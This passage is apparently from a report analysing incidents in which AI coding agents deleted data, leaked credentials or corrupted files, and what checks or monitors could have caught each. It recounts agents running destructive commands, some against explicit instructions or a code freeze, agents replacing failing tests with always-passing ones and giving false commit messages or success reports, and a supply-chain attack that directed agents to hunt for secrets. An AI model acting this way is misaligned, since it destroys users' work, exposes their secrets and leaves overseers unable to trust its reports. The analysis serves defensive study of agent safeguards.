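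The harm in Shumer's command, as recorded, is clear from its text. A checker only had to know that a folder directly under `/Users` on a Mac is normally someone's home directory. If the agent had written `rm -rf "$HOME"` instead, the checker would also have needed the variable's current value, because the careful version of the procedure ends with the same text.

Other cases are even plainer because the command names what it will delete. In December 2025 a user asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository, and the agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders and the last is the home directory. Willison (2025) quotes the command from Claude's reading of the user's log. A month earlier Google's coding tool Antigravity, while clearing a project's cache, ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, the Windows command for deleting everything on drive D without asking for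 confirmation. The user described the loss on Reddit and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, attempts to recover the data largely failed. Google replied that it was investigating.

A quoting error can cause the same result even when the path in the command looks harmless. Gizmochina (2026) describes a user who asked for a script to remove Python's cache folders, which Python can regenerate. The script ran in PowerShell and passed the deletion to the older `cmd` shell. It put backslashes before the quotation marks around the path, which did not work across the two shells. The path was cut to a single backslash, which in Windows means the top of the current drive. The user lost the contents of drive F, including project files.

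A similar report on OpenAI's user forum includes the command. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who had asked Codex to move a project folder found other files in the surrounding directory gone. The deletion command began as follows:

`cmd /c "rd /s /q "X:\Nekolyst Projects\VS Code Extensions\dialogue-metadata-editor""`

To a reader, this command targets one folder, several levels down. But the path contains spaces and sits inside two sets of quotation marks, so the shells probably split it at a space and passed on only fragments. This user recovered the files from a synchronised copy. Others in the thread reported losing 240, 370 and 700 gigabytes, mostly with full access switched on. OpenAI staff replied that the team was aware and urged caution with that mode. Few of these users posted a command, and the thread may mix several faults. One contributor described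 a Mac whose Documents folder emptied seconds before the agent's first session began, with no matching deletion in the log.

Judged by its text alone, the quoted command is context-dependent, because it names one project folder to delete. A check would have needed the path that `rd` would receive after both shells had processed the line. Given that path, the F drive deletion would have been as self-evident as Antigravity's.

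### Which of these a rule would have stopped

Deletion commands are easy to match, so for almost every incident somebody could write a rule that would have caught it. The more often ordinary work contains the same words, the more harmless commands the rule would also catch.

| Incident | A rule that would have caught it | Ordinary work that the rule would also catch |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Stop any request containing `volumeDelete` | Removal of old test volumes |
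| DataTalks.Club | Stop `terraform destroy` | Removal of temporary systems, including the duplicates |
| AWS and Kiro | Unknown without the command | Unknown |
| OpenClaw | Stop every email deletion | For Yue, none before her approval; for other users, most inbox cleaning |
| Shumer's home directory | Stop recursive deletion of a home directory | Almost none |
| Drive F | Stop recursive deletion of a drive's top level, after working out the path | Almost none |

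Only the home directory and drive cases support the claim that the harm was blatant. A rule against erasing a home directory or a whole drive could apply everywhere and rarely interfere with legitimate work. The rule has to check the final path, though, because a pattern that looks for `d:\` or a tilde in the agent's text would have caught Antigravity's command and the December 2025 command but missed the drive F script.

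The PocketOS rule, a pause at each `volumeDelete`, would probably have delayed Crane's company very little, since few coding tasks call for deleting a storage volume, and Crane would have had good reason to refuse the request. But somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand. Hosting companies name their operations differently, and the rule against destructive commands that the agent quoted covered only Git. Crane proposed instead that the hosting company require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. This would have worked without anyone at PocketOS foreseeing the call, but it would also hold up the automated scripts that, as Abdelwahab notes, rely on requests running immediately.

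Even a crude rule like "ask before deleting" would have been right for OpenClaw, because that was all Yue had asked for. The same rule would annoy another user who wants the newsletters gone by morning. No wording of the rule can suit both users, because they asked for different things.

At DataTalks.Club, a rule that paused the command and asked the user for approval would probably also have failed. Grigorev had seen the proposal, knew Terraform well enough to teach it, and let the command run because he believed the state file listed only duplicates. He would have learned nothing new from a prompt that read `terraform destroy`, but he might have if it had named the course database.

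## Data destroyed by commands that looked routine

A careful reader can tell from the text of `terraform destroy` that something will be deleted, and can ask what. In five other incidents, agents ran commands that destroyed data the command text did not mention. Some of these commands mentioned only a move or a comparison, which a reviewer has little reason to stop. Others mentioned deleting something the user was happy to lose, such as an outdated copy, but also destroyed something else. A reviewer is more likely to check a deletion, but may approve it after confirming that the item it names is disposable.

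### Settings that lead to the live database

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, tried Replit's agent in July 2025 and posted about it as he went. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he discovered on the ninth day that the agent had deleted his live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", and he had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*.

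The main accounts of the case don't identify the command that removed the data. Fortune reports that the agent admitted to running unauthorised commands, and the AI Incident Database calls them destructive, but neither quotes them. Much of the story comes from the agent's answers, which are weak evidence. Lemkin asked a leading question, whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and the agent agreed. It also told him that a rollback would not work, but The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation described rollback as covering database changes, and Lemkin did get his data back.

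The best source on the cause is Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically, which suggests that Lemkin's project lacked this separation. Wang and colleagues also blame a shared database. They based their test-suite experiment on this incident, but they chose running the tests as the action, and Lemkin's agent may have run something else.

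We can't assign the Replit incident a level without knowing which command the agent ran. If it ran a command to drop the tables, which deletes them from the database, the action was context-dependent, because developers often drop tables in a test database. If it ran tests or updated the database's structure, the action was ordinary-looking. In either case, a monitor with information about the freeze could have blocked any change, regardless of which database the command would reach.

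A better-documented loss at the blogging service Wisp shows how a development command can reach a production database. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent working in a worktree, a second working copy of a Git project. The folder contained a `.env` file, which stores a project's settings, including in this case the address of the production database. The agent picked up the address from that file without searching for production credentials. Wisp concluded that without the file, the same command would have reached a local database and done no damage.

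Some routine-looking commands for updating a database can also delete data. One is `prisma db push`, from Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure, or schema. The command changes the database to match the schema in the project's code. If someone has removed a column from the code, the command can remove that column from the database, along with its data. Will Madden of Prisma describes this behaviour in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026).

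The tool warns before it destroys data, but according to Madden the warning may not stop an agent. When a program runs the command with nobody there to answer a prompt, the error message includes the option that overrides the warning, `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to make the command succeed can simply add it. Other database tools have similar override options. In one Claude Code session, Madden reports, a request about a single schema field ended with 87 dropped tables because the `.env` file pointed to production. Plain `db push` is coded as ordinary-looking, but a command with `--accept-data-loss` is coded as context-dependent because the option's name states the risk.

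### A comparison that empties a database

On 28 July 2026, a developer rebuilding part of a personal website gave Claude Opus 5 access to the site's Supabase database and let the agent explore the code, run commands and repair problems with the schema. About ten minutes later, the developer lost the database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* identifies the command that destroyed it as `prisma migrate diff`, with the address of the live database supplied as the "shadow database".

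Prisma's `diff` command compares two versions of a database schema and reports how they differ. Sometimes a version exists only as a folder of migrations, which are files of instructions that each change the schema a little. Prisma then works out the resulting schema by running the migrations in an empty scratch database, called the shadow database. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that the tool usually creates and deletes this database itself when it prepares a new migration. Some hosting companies don't allow that, so the developer has to create one and supply its address.

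When the agent supplied the live address instead, the procedure worked as follows:

1. Prisma connected to the live database, which it had been told was disposable.
2. It cleared the database to get an empty starting point, without asking for confirmation.
3. It ran the project's migrations, which created tables with no rows in them.

According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), the reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 saved comparisons, and its records of users, reviews and likes. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared entirely because the migrations folder was out of date and had no instructions for creating them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

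This action is ordinary-looking. A user called azarapersi, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, reported making the same error on Railway's forum and gave the full command, which had this form:

`npx prisma migrate diff --from-migrations [folder] --to-schema-datamodel [file] --shadow-database-url [address]`

Nothing in the command refers to deletion, and "diff" suggests that it only reads data. But the command includes the live database's address, so a reader who recognised the address and knew that Prisma wipes the shadow database could have predicted the loss from the command alone. At Wisp, the address was in a settings file, so reading the agent's commands more closely would not have been enough.

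Prisma already had a check meant for agents. According to Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, the tool detects when a popular agent such as Claude Code or Cursor has started it, and requires explicit confirmation before it runs `migrate reset`, which wipes a database on purpose. In July 2026, shortly before the Supabase loss, Prisma (2026) extended the check to `db push --accept-data-loss`. The wording of both commands shows that they may destroy data. Neither announcement covers `migrate diff`, which can also empty a database if given the wrong address.

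Madden argues that such losses are failures of tools rather than of agents. His article also promotes a tool, Prisma 8, which compares schemas without a shadow database, so users cannot enter the wrong address for one. The forum report partly supports him, because azarapersi describes the mistake as their own. But the Supabase developer had also given the agent unrestricted access to production, which a different tool would not have changed.

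### Folders that lead somewhere else

File paths can mislead in a similar way. A Windows junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another folder elsewhere on the disk. A program that opens the junction gets the other folder's files, with paths that seem to be inside the folder where the program started.

Suppose a developer keeps working files in `live` and tests changes in `mirror`. To save space, the mirror contains a junction called `data` instead of a second copy of the files:

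```
live\
    model.py
    prices.csv
mirror\
    notes.txt
    data        (junction to live)
```

A developer wants a fresh mirror, so an agent writes a script to empty the old one. The script deletes every file it finds and does the same in every folder.

| Command | Files left in `live` | Entries left in `mirror` |
|---|---|---|
| Before the script runs | `model.py`, `prices.csv` | `notes.txt`, `data` |
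| `del mirror\notes.txt` | `model.py`, `prices.csv` | `data` |
| `del mirror\data\model.py` | `prices.csv` | `data` |
| `del mirror\data\prices.csv` | None | `data` |

Every path begins with `mirror`, and none of the commands contains `live`. Afterward, the junction still exists but points to an empty folder. The script should have run `rmdir mirror\data` first, which removes the junction without deleting the files it points to.

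A developer reported a much larger loss of this kind in September 2026. He had given Claude Code 11 repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he told it to make copies, fix and test those, and leave the original working environment alone. The first ten jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a mirror that contained 614 junctions (directory links) to his working files.

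Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the project's existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement to delete the old copy. The replacement followed the junctions, and its log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer identified the other 48,218 as files from the live project. The script deleted all of them in 103 seconds and had finished before the agent wrote "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something".

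The deletions also affected the `.git` folder, where Git stores a project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine. These details all come from his Reddit post, which he has since deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

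The failure is plausible, because human programmers have made the same mistake. A bug report for the 3D graphics program Blender, *Junction addon directories have their contents nuked when loadin preferences*, describes how, if an add-on's folder was a junction, Blender could delete the files behind it when a user moved to a new version.

The junction incident is coded as context-dependent because the script openly deleted files, and whether that was harmful depended on where the folders led. The coding counts the script as part of the action because the agent had just written it and a harness could have read it. A check of only the command that started the script would probably have found nothing unusual.

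Reading the developer's instructions might not have helped either. He wanted the mirror rebuilt and the originals left alone, and all the script's paths were inside the mirror. A monitor that compared the script with his request could reasonably have concluded that the agent was doing what he asked.

### Placeholders in place of files

To save space, a Mac using iCloud Drive, Apple's online storage service, can keep a file's name on the disk but its contents only on Apple's servers. In older versions of macOS, a placeholder took the file's place. It was typically under 200 bytes, however large the document, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS Sonoma has changed iCloud Drive radically* (2023).

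People lost files because of these placeholders long before they had agents. IBTimes UK's *Apple iCloud Drive bug permanently deletes files without warning* describes users who set up a new Mac and dragged files out of iCloud Drive before the files had downloaded. The Mac copied only the placeholder, and the original on Apple's servers was lost.

In one case, Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files and documents, copied iCloud placeholders and then removed the originals. Copying a file before removing the original is a careful way to move it, and the copying appears to succeed because a placeholder is itself a small file. But the real contents are stored only online, and iCloud Drive deletes the online copy when the original is removed from the Mac.

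First-hand details of the Cowork case are scarce, and the placeholders may not have worked exactly like the older ones. The Eclectic Light Company reports that macOS Sonoma, released in 2023, radically changed how a Mac handles files kept only online. The case is provisionally classed as context-dependent. If the agent copied the files and then removed the originals, the second command was visibly a deletion, but it would destroy data only if the copies were placeholders. If the agent instead moved the files with a single command, the action was ordinary-looking.

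### A folder that never existed

The Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, lost a user's files in July 2025 without any link, placeholder or shared setting. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying it out, asked it to rename the current folder and move its files into a new subfolder. The sequence, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*, was short:

1. The agent tried to create the new folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.
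2. It moved the files, one at a time, to the folder that did not exist.
3. It listed the original folder, found it empty and declared this stage complete.

Accounts of what happened to the files differ. Vanlightly writes that the moves deleted them one by one. In the discussion of anuraag2601's *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, the agent said it had sent them to "an unknown location". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* gives the most precise account, in which the moves overwrote all but one file.

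That version fits how move commands commonly work. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside it. If nothing with that name exists, the command renames the file. Suppose an agent moves `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt` to `archive`, a folder it wrongly believes it has created. The first move renames `a.txt` to `archive`. The second replaces that file with `b.txt`, and the third replaces it again with `c.txt`, so only the contents of `c.txt` survive, in a file named `archive`. Only some versions of the command prompt for confirmation before overwriting a file.

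The action looks ordinary because Gupta had asked for each of these steps and none of them named a deletion. The same move commands would have been safe if the folder had existed. A check needed the result of the earlier command to recognise the danger, and that result is not in the text of the later ones.

### What a quick look would have found

In each of the five incidents, someone who knew what to look for could probably have found the hazard in seconds with tools already on the machine.

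| Incident | A look before the harmful command | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Read the database address in the development settings | Probably the live database |
| Supabase and Prisma | Compare the shadow address with the live one | The same database |
| Windows junctions | List the mirror's folders with `dir`, which labels junctions | 614 links out of the mirror |
| Cowork and iCloud | Check whether the files have downloaded | Placeholders |
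| Gemini CLI | List the new folder | No such folder |

Each of these checks takes little effort, but it finds only one kind of hazard. Listing the junctions would not have helped the Supabase developer, and comparing database addresses would not have saved Gupta's files. An agent can't run every check before every move or comparison, and the wording of these commands doesn't show which check is needed. The Gemini case is the exception, because it always makes sense to confirm that a folder exists before moving anything into it.

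Agents do check their work, but their checks can miss lost data. The Gemini agent listed the source folder, which would have been empty whether the files had been moved successfully or lost. Listing the destination would have shown whether they had arrived. If the files are placeholders for online documents, even checking the destination can mislead, because a copied placeholder matches its source exactly. To detect the problem, the agent would have to open a file or compare its size with that of the online document.

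In the junction incident, a cautious agent might have printed the list of files before deleting them. Depending on how the script built its paths, the list could have shown 55,550 files, all apparently inside the mirror. The only sign of a problem would have been the total, and noticing it would have required knowing that the mirror itself held about 7,300 files.

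## Leaked credentials and private data

A file's owner is less likely to notice when an agent leaks the file than when it deletes it, because after a leak the original stays in place and everything keeps working. In 8% of the harmful cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user knew, the user was still unaware. Security researchers had reported these cases, and typically a credential had gone silently to an attacker.

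A leak is also harder to undo. A backup can restore a deleted file, but a leaked credential, as Zhong and colleagues put it, "cannot be unread". Its owner can revoke it, which makes the service that issued it stop accepting it, but often nobody does. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that 64% of those it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked when retested in January 2026. Other private data, such as a customer's billing record or a picture of an unreleased product, can't be revoked at all.

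### One push, four outcomes

Suppose a company maintains a small software library that anyone may use. It has a private repository for its staff and a public one for everybody else, and both contain the same code so far. An agent finishes a change and runs this command:

`git push origin main`

The command sends saved changes from the user's machine to another copy of the project. `main` is the name of a line of work, and `origin` is a nickname for the destination. Git looks up the nickname's address in the project's settings, so the command is identical for both repositories. The change might only fix a typo, or it might also contain a live API key that the agent wrote into the code to get a test running.

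| What the agent sends | `origin` is the private repository | `origin` is the public repository |
|---|---|---|
| The correction | Routine: colleagues get the fix | Routine: everybody gets the fix |
| The correction and a live key | Internal exposure: all staff with access can read the key | Public leak: anybody can copy the key and use it |

Exposing credentials internally is less serious than leaking them publicly, but attackers can still get them. In October 2025 attackers copied 570 gigabytes of data, including API keys and database credentials, from 28,000 repositories on an internal server at the software company Red Hat. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. It suspects that developers are less careful when they think nobody outside will see the code.

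The push is coded as context-dependent because its text shows that data is going to another machine, but not what the data is or who can read it there. To single out the public leak, a check must cover both the contents and the destination. A check on the destination alone would have to block every push to the public repository, including the corrected typing error, while a check on the contents alone would treat the two pushes with a key alike. Git can list the outgoing changes and print the address, but a monitor can't tell from the address whether the repository is public and would have to query GitHub.

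Even pushing the correction is harmless only because the public repository already contains the rest of the code. If `origin` pointed to a new, empty public repository, Git would send the branch's whole history along with the fix.

### Screenshots in public repositories

The choice of where to upload images caused a much larger leak in 2026. In September, the security company Glow reported in *PixelLeak* that it had found more than 13,000 internal images in public GitHub repositories. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations, including a leading AI lab and one of the world's largest technology companies.

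The leaks began when developers asked agents to change a user interface and attach screenshots to the pull request, the page where colleagues review a proposed change. GitHub allowed image uploads to pull requests only through a web browser, but the agents worked from the command line. Some agents instead put the images in a public repository and linked to them from the pull request.

Glow reproduced this with Claude Code and the model Opus 5, asking the agent to change the colour of the header in a private Minesweeper project and show the result. The agent reasoned that GitHub can't display images from a private repository in a pull request, because it fetches them without logging in. The agent also had to keep everything except one file out of the project's repository, so it created a public repository for the two screenshots. In the reasoning that Glow quotes, the agent doesn't mention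 whether the images were confidential.

In the real cases, the screenshots often showed private information. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published screenshots of a utility company's billing records. Images from a financial services firm included a withdrawal screen for a named client. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround within a week as a skill, a set of instructions that an agent can reuse. With it, they published more than 1,000 images and videos of the vendor's software, including features that customers were not due to get for weeks or months.

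In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository an employee had created under their own username. A security team that watches only the company's GitHub account wouldn't see them. The manufacturer's images were still online when Glow got in touch. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which analyses incidents involving coding agents and developer credentials, describes a related weakness in online services, which can't tell an agent's actions from those of the person whose account it uses.

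Glow is the only source for the scale of the leak, and it didn't name the organisations. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) repeats Glow's figures. Agents may not have posted every image. About a third of the organisations had developers who used gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code review, and a person can run it as easily as an agent can. However, Glow says every case it investigated began with a request to an agent.

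Whether these actions look harmful depends on context. A command that creates a public repository normally contains the word "public", so a reader can tell that something will be published, but not whether it is a game or a client's financial information. Commands for later uploads to the same repository would probably not contain that word. It is also unclear whether the developer consented to publication, because they wanted reviewers to see the images but may never have thought about who else could.

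Anthropic gives an example of a similar action that Claude Code's auto mode is designed to block. An agent tried to share a script for debugging by posting it as a Gist, GitHub's format for short pieces of text. The user might have considered the script confidential, but if they were happy to share it, the block would be a false positive.

### Credentials in the wrong place

Credentials can leak within a company. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes a case where an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic blames an overeager model, but describes the incident in a single line, without giving the command or saying whether anyone else read the token. If other staff could read files on the cluster, they could have acted on GitHub as that engineer.

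This report provisionally codes the upload as context-dependent. Agents routinely copy files to a cluster to run a job there, and this upload was harmful only because one of the files was a credential. A rule against sending data outside the company would not have covered the upload, because the data never left the company.

In three of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent leaked secrets, or risked doing so, simply by reading a file:

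- Claude displayed the full contents of three settings files in a conversation, exposing at least eight API tokens and passwords.
- Codex read a project's `.env` file without permission while looking for the cause of a failing test.
- Cursor ran `cat ~/.npmrc`, which prints npm's settings, and exposed a token for npm to the model. Cursor's sandbox was switched on, but it let the agent read the whole disk.

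None of these reports describes a stranger obtaining the secret. But the model that receives it usually runs on another company's servers, and the secret may remain in the saved conversation. Some users will accept that because they already trust the provider with their code, while others will have employers who require them to replace the token.

Reading a file is not usually risky, so these three cases are close to the border between context-dependent and ordinary-looking. They are coded as context-dependent because the files are well known for holding credentials, so a reader who recognises the name `.npmrc` can see the risk. An action is coded as ordinary-looking if the secret appears unexpectedly, for example when an agent runs a program that prints its password at startup.

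Checks designed to prevent damage can miss reads. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in file reads skip the reviewing model in auto mode because they can't modify anything. Auto mode is still meant to block broader searches for secrets. In another example from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings and configuration files for other API tokens, which auto mode would block because the tokens might belong to a different task.

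### The attack on Nx

In late August 2025, attackers trying to steal secrets published altered versions of the packages for Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. The malicious code searched for credentials on any machine that installed the packages. If it found a coding agent, it also prompted the agent to look for files that might contain secrets. It then uploaded what it had collected to public repositories that it created in the victims' GitHub accounts.

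The stolen credentials therefore ended up in the same kind of place as the screenshots, a new public repository under an employee's name. Checking only the destination couldn't have distinguished theft from a clumsy attempt to help a reviewer.

The malicious code itself started the agent and gave it the search as its task, so this was not an ordinary prompt injection. A monitor comparing the agent's actions with the request would have found that they matched, because the attacker had written the request.

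The install command is ordinary-looking because developers install and update packages all the time, and its text doesn't show what a package contains. The agent's search is context-dependent, since a developer might ask for the same search to clean up stray passwords.

GitGuardian measured how much such a search can find, using data from Shai-Hulud 2, a later attack that also spread through npm packages. It found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 compromised machines, and at least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. On 44% of the machines, it found more than ten secrets. Most of the machines were automated build servers, so the figures don't describe a typical laptop. An agent working on such a machine may be able to read the same secrets, even if no attacker is involved.

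### What a secret scanner recognises

Pattern matching works better on credentials than on most other dangerous text because many services issue keys in a fixed format that software can recognise. One common type of GitHub token is `ghp_` followed by 36 letters and digits. Such a string almost never appears by chance, so a secret scanner can find it without any information about the project. GitHub's own scanner, Push Protection, can block a push that contains a credential it recognises, so in the push example it could stop the API key from reaching the public repository.

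GitGuardian's "specific detectors", which match secrets with fixed formats, accounted for 55.4% of the secrets it found in 2025. The rest came from generic detectors, which look for strings that seem random and check the surrounding text. Generic detectors can find private keys and a company's own tokens, but with less certainty. A password like `summer2024` doesn't look random, so a scanner has to rely on a nearby label such as "password".

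Detection rules for new services also arrive late. In 2025, GitGuardian added 105 specific detectors and found 113,000 new leaked keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose popularity had just surged. GitGuardian argues that keys from newer vendors are much more likely to get past Push Protection.

For some services, a scanner can test whether a credential it finds still works by trying it. GitGuardian checked 24,008 secrets from configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked. The others may have expired or been impossible to test. According to GitGuardian, 46% of critical leaked secrets can't be tested automatically, so a company that responds only to confirmed secrets will miss many critical ones.

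Some of these keys were in the files because developers had followed setup guides. GitGuardian found that popular guides for MCP tools show users how to put a key directly into the configuration file. An agent that follows such a guide saves a settings file, which looks ordinary, and the key leaks later when somebody publishes the project.

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of public commits grew by 43% over the same period, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that the previous year's figures are "a vendor measurement, not a census", because they depend on what the detectors cover and how the company handles duplicates.

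These numbers are of little use for estimating a scanner's error rates. Calculating a false negative rate requires knowing how many secrets the scanner missed, and the numbers include only the secrets it found.

### Secrets in commits written with AI

GitGuardian also examined public GitHub commits that list Claude Code as a co-author. In 2025, 3.2% of these commits contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

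The difference may not be permanent. In the monthly figures, the rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for people working without it. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, which matched the human rate. GitGuardian links the improvement to the release of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in late September, but says changes in how people used the tool may also have contributed.

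The annual and monthly figures are inconsistent. If 3.2% of the year's commits contained a secret, the average was at least 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, but the highest monthly rate reported was 31. GitGuardian may have removed duplicates from only one set of figures. Until that is clear, the comparison within each set is more reliable than the exact rates.

Even if the difference is real, the agent may not have caused it. For much of the year, commits with Claude Code contained about twice as many lines as others, so each had more places where a secret could appear. People who use coding agents may also build more software that needs API keys, or have less experience handling them. The co-author line doesn't show who put the key in the file or who decided to publish it. GitGuardian stresses that developers still control what they accept and push.

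### Private material with no fixed format

A credential scanner would have found little in the screenshots. Glow warns affected companies that scanners "read text, not pixels." A person can read a key in a screenshot, but the image has no text for a scanner to match against a pattern such as `ghp_`, a prefix used in GitHub tokens.

Private data in plain text can be just as hard to recognise. In March 2026 the security company CybelAngel found a public repository with 880 text files of notes belonging to a consultant at a French technology firm. CybelAngel's *How an AI Tool Pushed Client Strategy Notes to GitHub* reports that the files set off alerts for dozens of its customers, six of whom received formal reports about sensitive data. The repository stayed public for about 48 hours. Client strategy has no prefix or standard length that a scanner could match. CybelAngel could search for its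 customers' names, but a general scanner has no such list. If the tool published the notes with an ordinary push, the action was context-dependent, like the push of the API key.

Scanners can also miss credentials that leak in unusual ways. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that most detectors look for secrets written into source code. With agents, a password may instead be part of a plain-English instruction, or a program may print it and the harness pass it to the model. In the second case, a scanner may never have a commit to examine.

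Software that extracts text from images could find a legible token in a screenshot, and a language model could recognise a billing table. But the image alone would not show whether the customers in the table were real. Developers often fill test systems with invented names and amounts, and a screenshot of a test system can look exactly like one of the live system. A check would have to identify the database that supplied the page or trace the records from that database to the upload.

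## Silent corruption and false reports

When an agent saves the wrong contents to a file, the file's name and location stay the same, and the user may not open it again for weeks. Reported cases include stubs in place of working code, invented values, truncated files, and tests that can no longer fail. Each resulted from an agent writing to a file, which users routinely ask coding agents to do.

### A one-line edit that cut a file short

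In July 2026, a Cursor user had the agent rename one object in a scene file for Unity, a program for building games. The file was about 12 MB and had 452,917 lines. The edit should have changed one line and added 12 bytes. Instead, Git showed two lines added and 149,334 deleted.

The user's bug report, *Agent StrReplace truncates files > 8 MiB (silent data loss)*, explains the loss, and Cursor confirmed the explanation. The harness's built-in edit tool read only the first 8 MiB (8,388,608 bytes) of the file. It changed the name in that part, then wrote the part back as the whole file. The resulting file was 8,388,620 bytes long and ended in the middle of a word. The write itself had completed, and the tool returned a success message.

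The model's request correctly named the file, the old text and the new text, so a monitor judging the tool call would have had good reason to approve it. When the user made the same edit with `sed`, a standard shell program, only one line changed. Cursor advised people to edit large files with `sed` until it had a fix. Version 3.24 returns an error for such an edit and leaves the file unchanged.

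The action looks ordinary. A check could have caught the harm only by comparing the file before and after the edit, but comparing the file's size would have been enough.

### A script that emptied the files it was editing

Google's Antigravity damaged about 54 source files at once while reorganising firmware, the software built into a device. _Z11, in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, gives a line of Python equivalent to the one the agent ran:

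`open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))`

The line empties a file before reading it, although it seems to read the file, transform the text and save the result. Python evaluates the left-hand part first, and opening a file in mode `"w"` empties it immediately, so the right-hand part reads an empty file. Many of the files ended up containing a single newline character, and Git showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines.

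The agent had correctly reported a successful build, but the build had run before the script. The user tried Antigravity's undo function, which had no visible effect, and then restored the project from Git, losing any work not yet committed. The person who replied on Google's forum said they could not reproduce the problem, so the user's account is the only evidence.

If the agent's command had this form, its harm was self-evident, though few people would notice it at a glance. A reader can tell from the text alone that the command will erase almost any file it is given, just as a reader who knows what the tilde means can tell what `rm -rf ~` will delete. A filter could look for this exact order of operations. A cruder rule against opening files in mode `"w"` would also block the safe version, which reads the file on one line and writes it on the next.

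### Working content replaced

A Makefile defines named shortcuts for a project, such as `make deploy` to put a new version online. On 15 June 2026, a Cursor agent cut one project's Makefile from about 110 lines to 31. According to the bug report *AI replaces entire file instead of editing it*, the agent kept only the new shortcuts for updating databases and a few related ones. It deleted shortcuts that people still used for deploying, testing and running the software.

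When an agent replaces a whole file, its request contains the new text but not the text being deleted. A reader of the request would have seen 31 lines of valid shortcuts. Comparing the old and new versions would have revealed the deletions, but the commit covered about 62 files, and the agent wrote in the commit message that it had removed "deprecated commands", though nobody had called them deprecated. A reviewer who trusted the message would have assumed the deletions were cleanup.

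Other replacements also remove the warning signs. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, the app builder Lovable responded to deployment errors by replacing a user's server function with a generic dummy. A dummy can deploy without errors, so the problem may seem fixed even though the user's code is gone.

Invented values can be even harder to spot. Another report in the collection concerns web addresses in Cyrillic letters, which computers store in an encoding called Punycode, as `xn--` followed by letters and digits that mean nothing to most readers. Claude made up incorrect encodings and wrote them into configuration files on a production system. One was a real address belonging to somebody else. A short program can decode these names, but a person comparing two by eye probably couldn't tell which was correct.

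### Tests that can no longer fail

Suppose a shop's software charges 20 for a basket that should cost 30. The test `expect(total(basket)).toBe(30)` correctly fails. An agent told to make the tests pass can fix the calculation or change the test.

In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, Cursor replaced a failing test with `expect(true).toBe(true)` and announced that the tests passed. They did pass, but the new line checks only that true is true, so it would pass whatever the software charged. A filter could catch that line, but the agent could get the same result by changing the test's expected price from 30 to 20. That edit would be correct if the shop had just introduced a discount, so a check would need the intended price to tell whether the edit was wrong.

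CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, looked for this behaviour in its logs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs. In at least 0.2% of the logs, the agent succeeded because it had commented out assertions, the lines of a test that compare the actual result with the expected one. The figure covers only benchmark tasks and only the cheating that CAISI found.

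### How documents change over twenty edits

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much damage an agent does over a long job, which can't be judged from a single bad edit. They used pairs of instructions that cancel out. For example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into one file per type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. If it makes no mistakes, it ends up with the original accounts.

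Each run chained ten of these round trips, making 20 edits. Every edit took place in a fresh session, so the model could not look back at the original. The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

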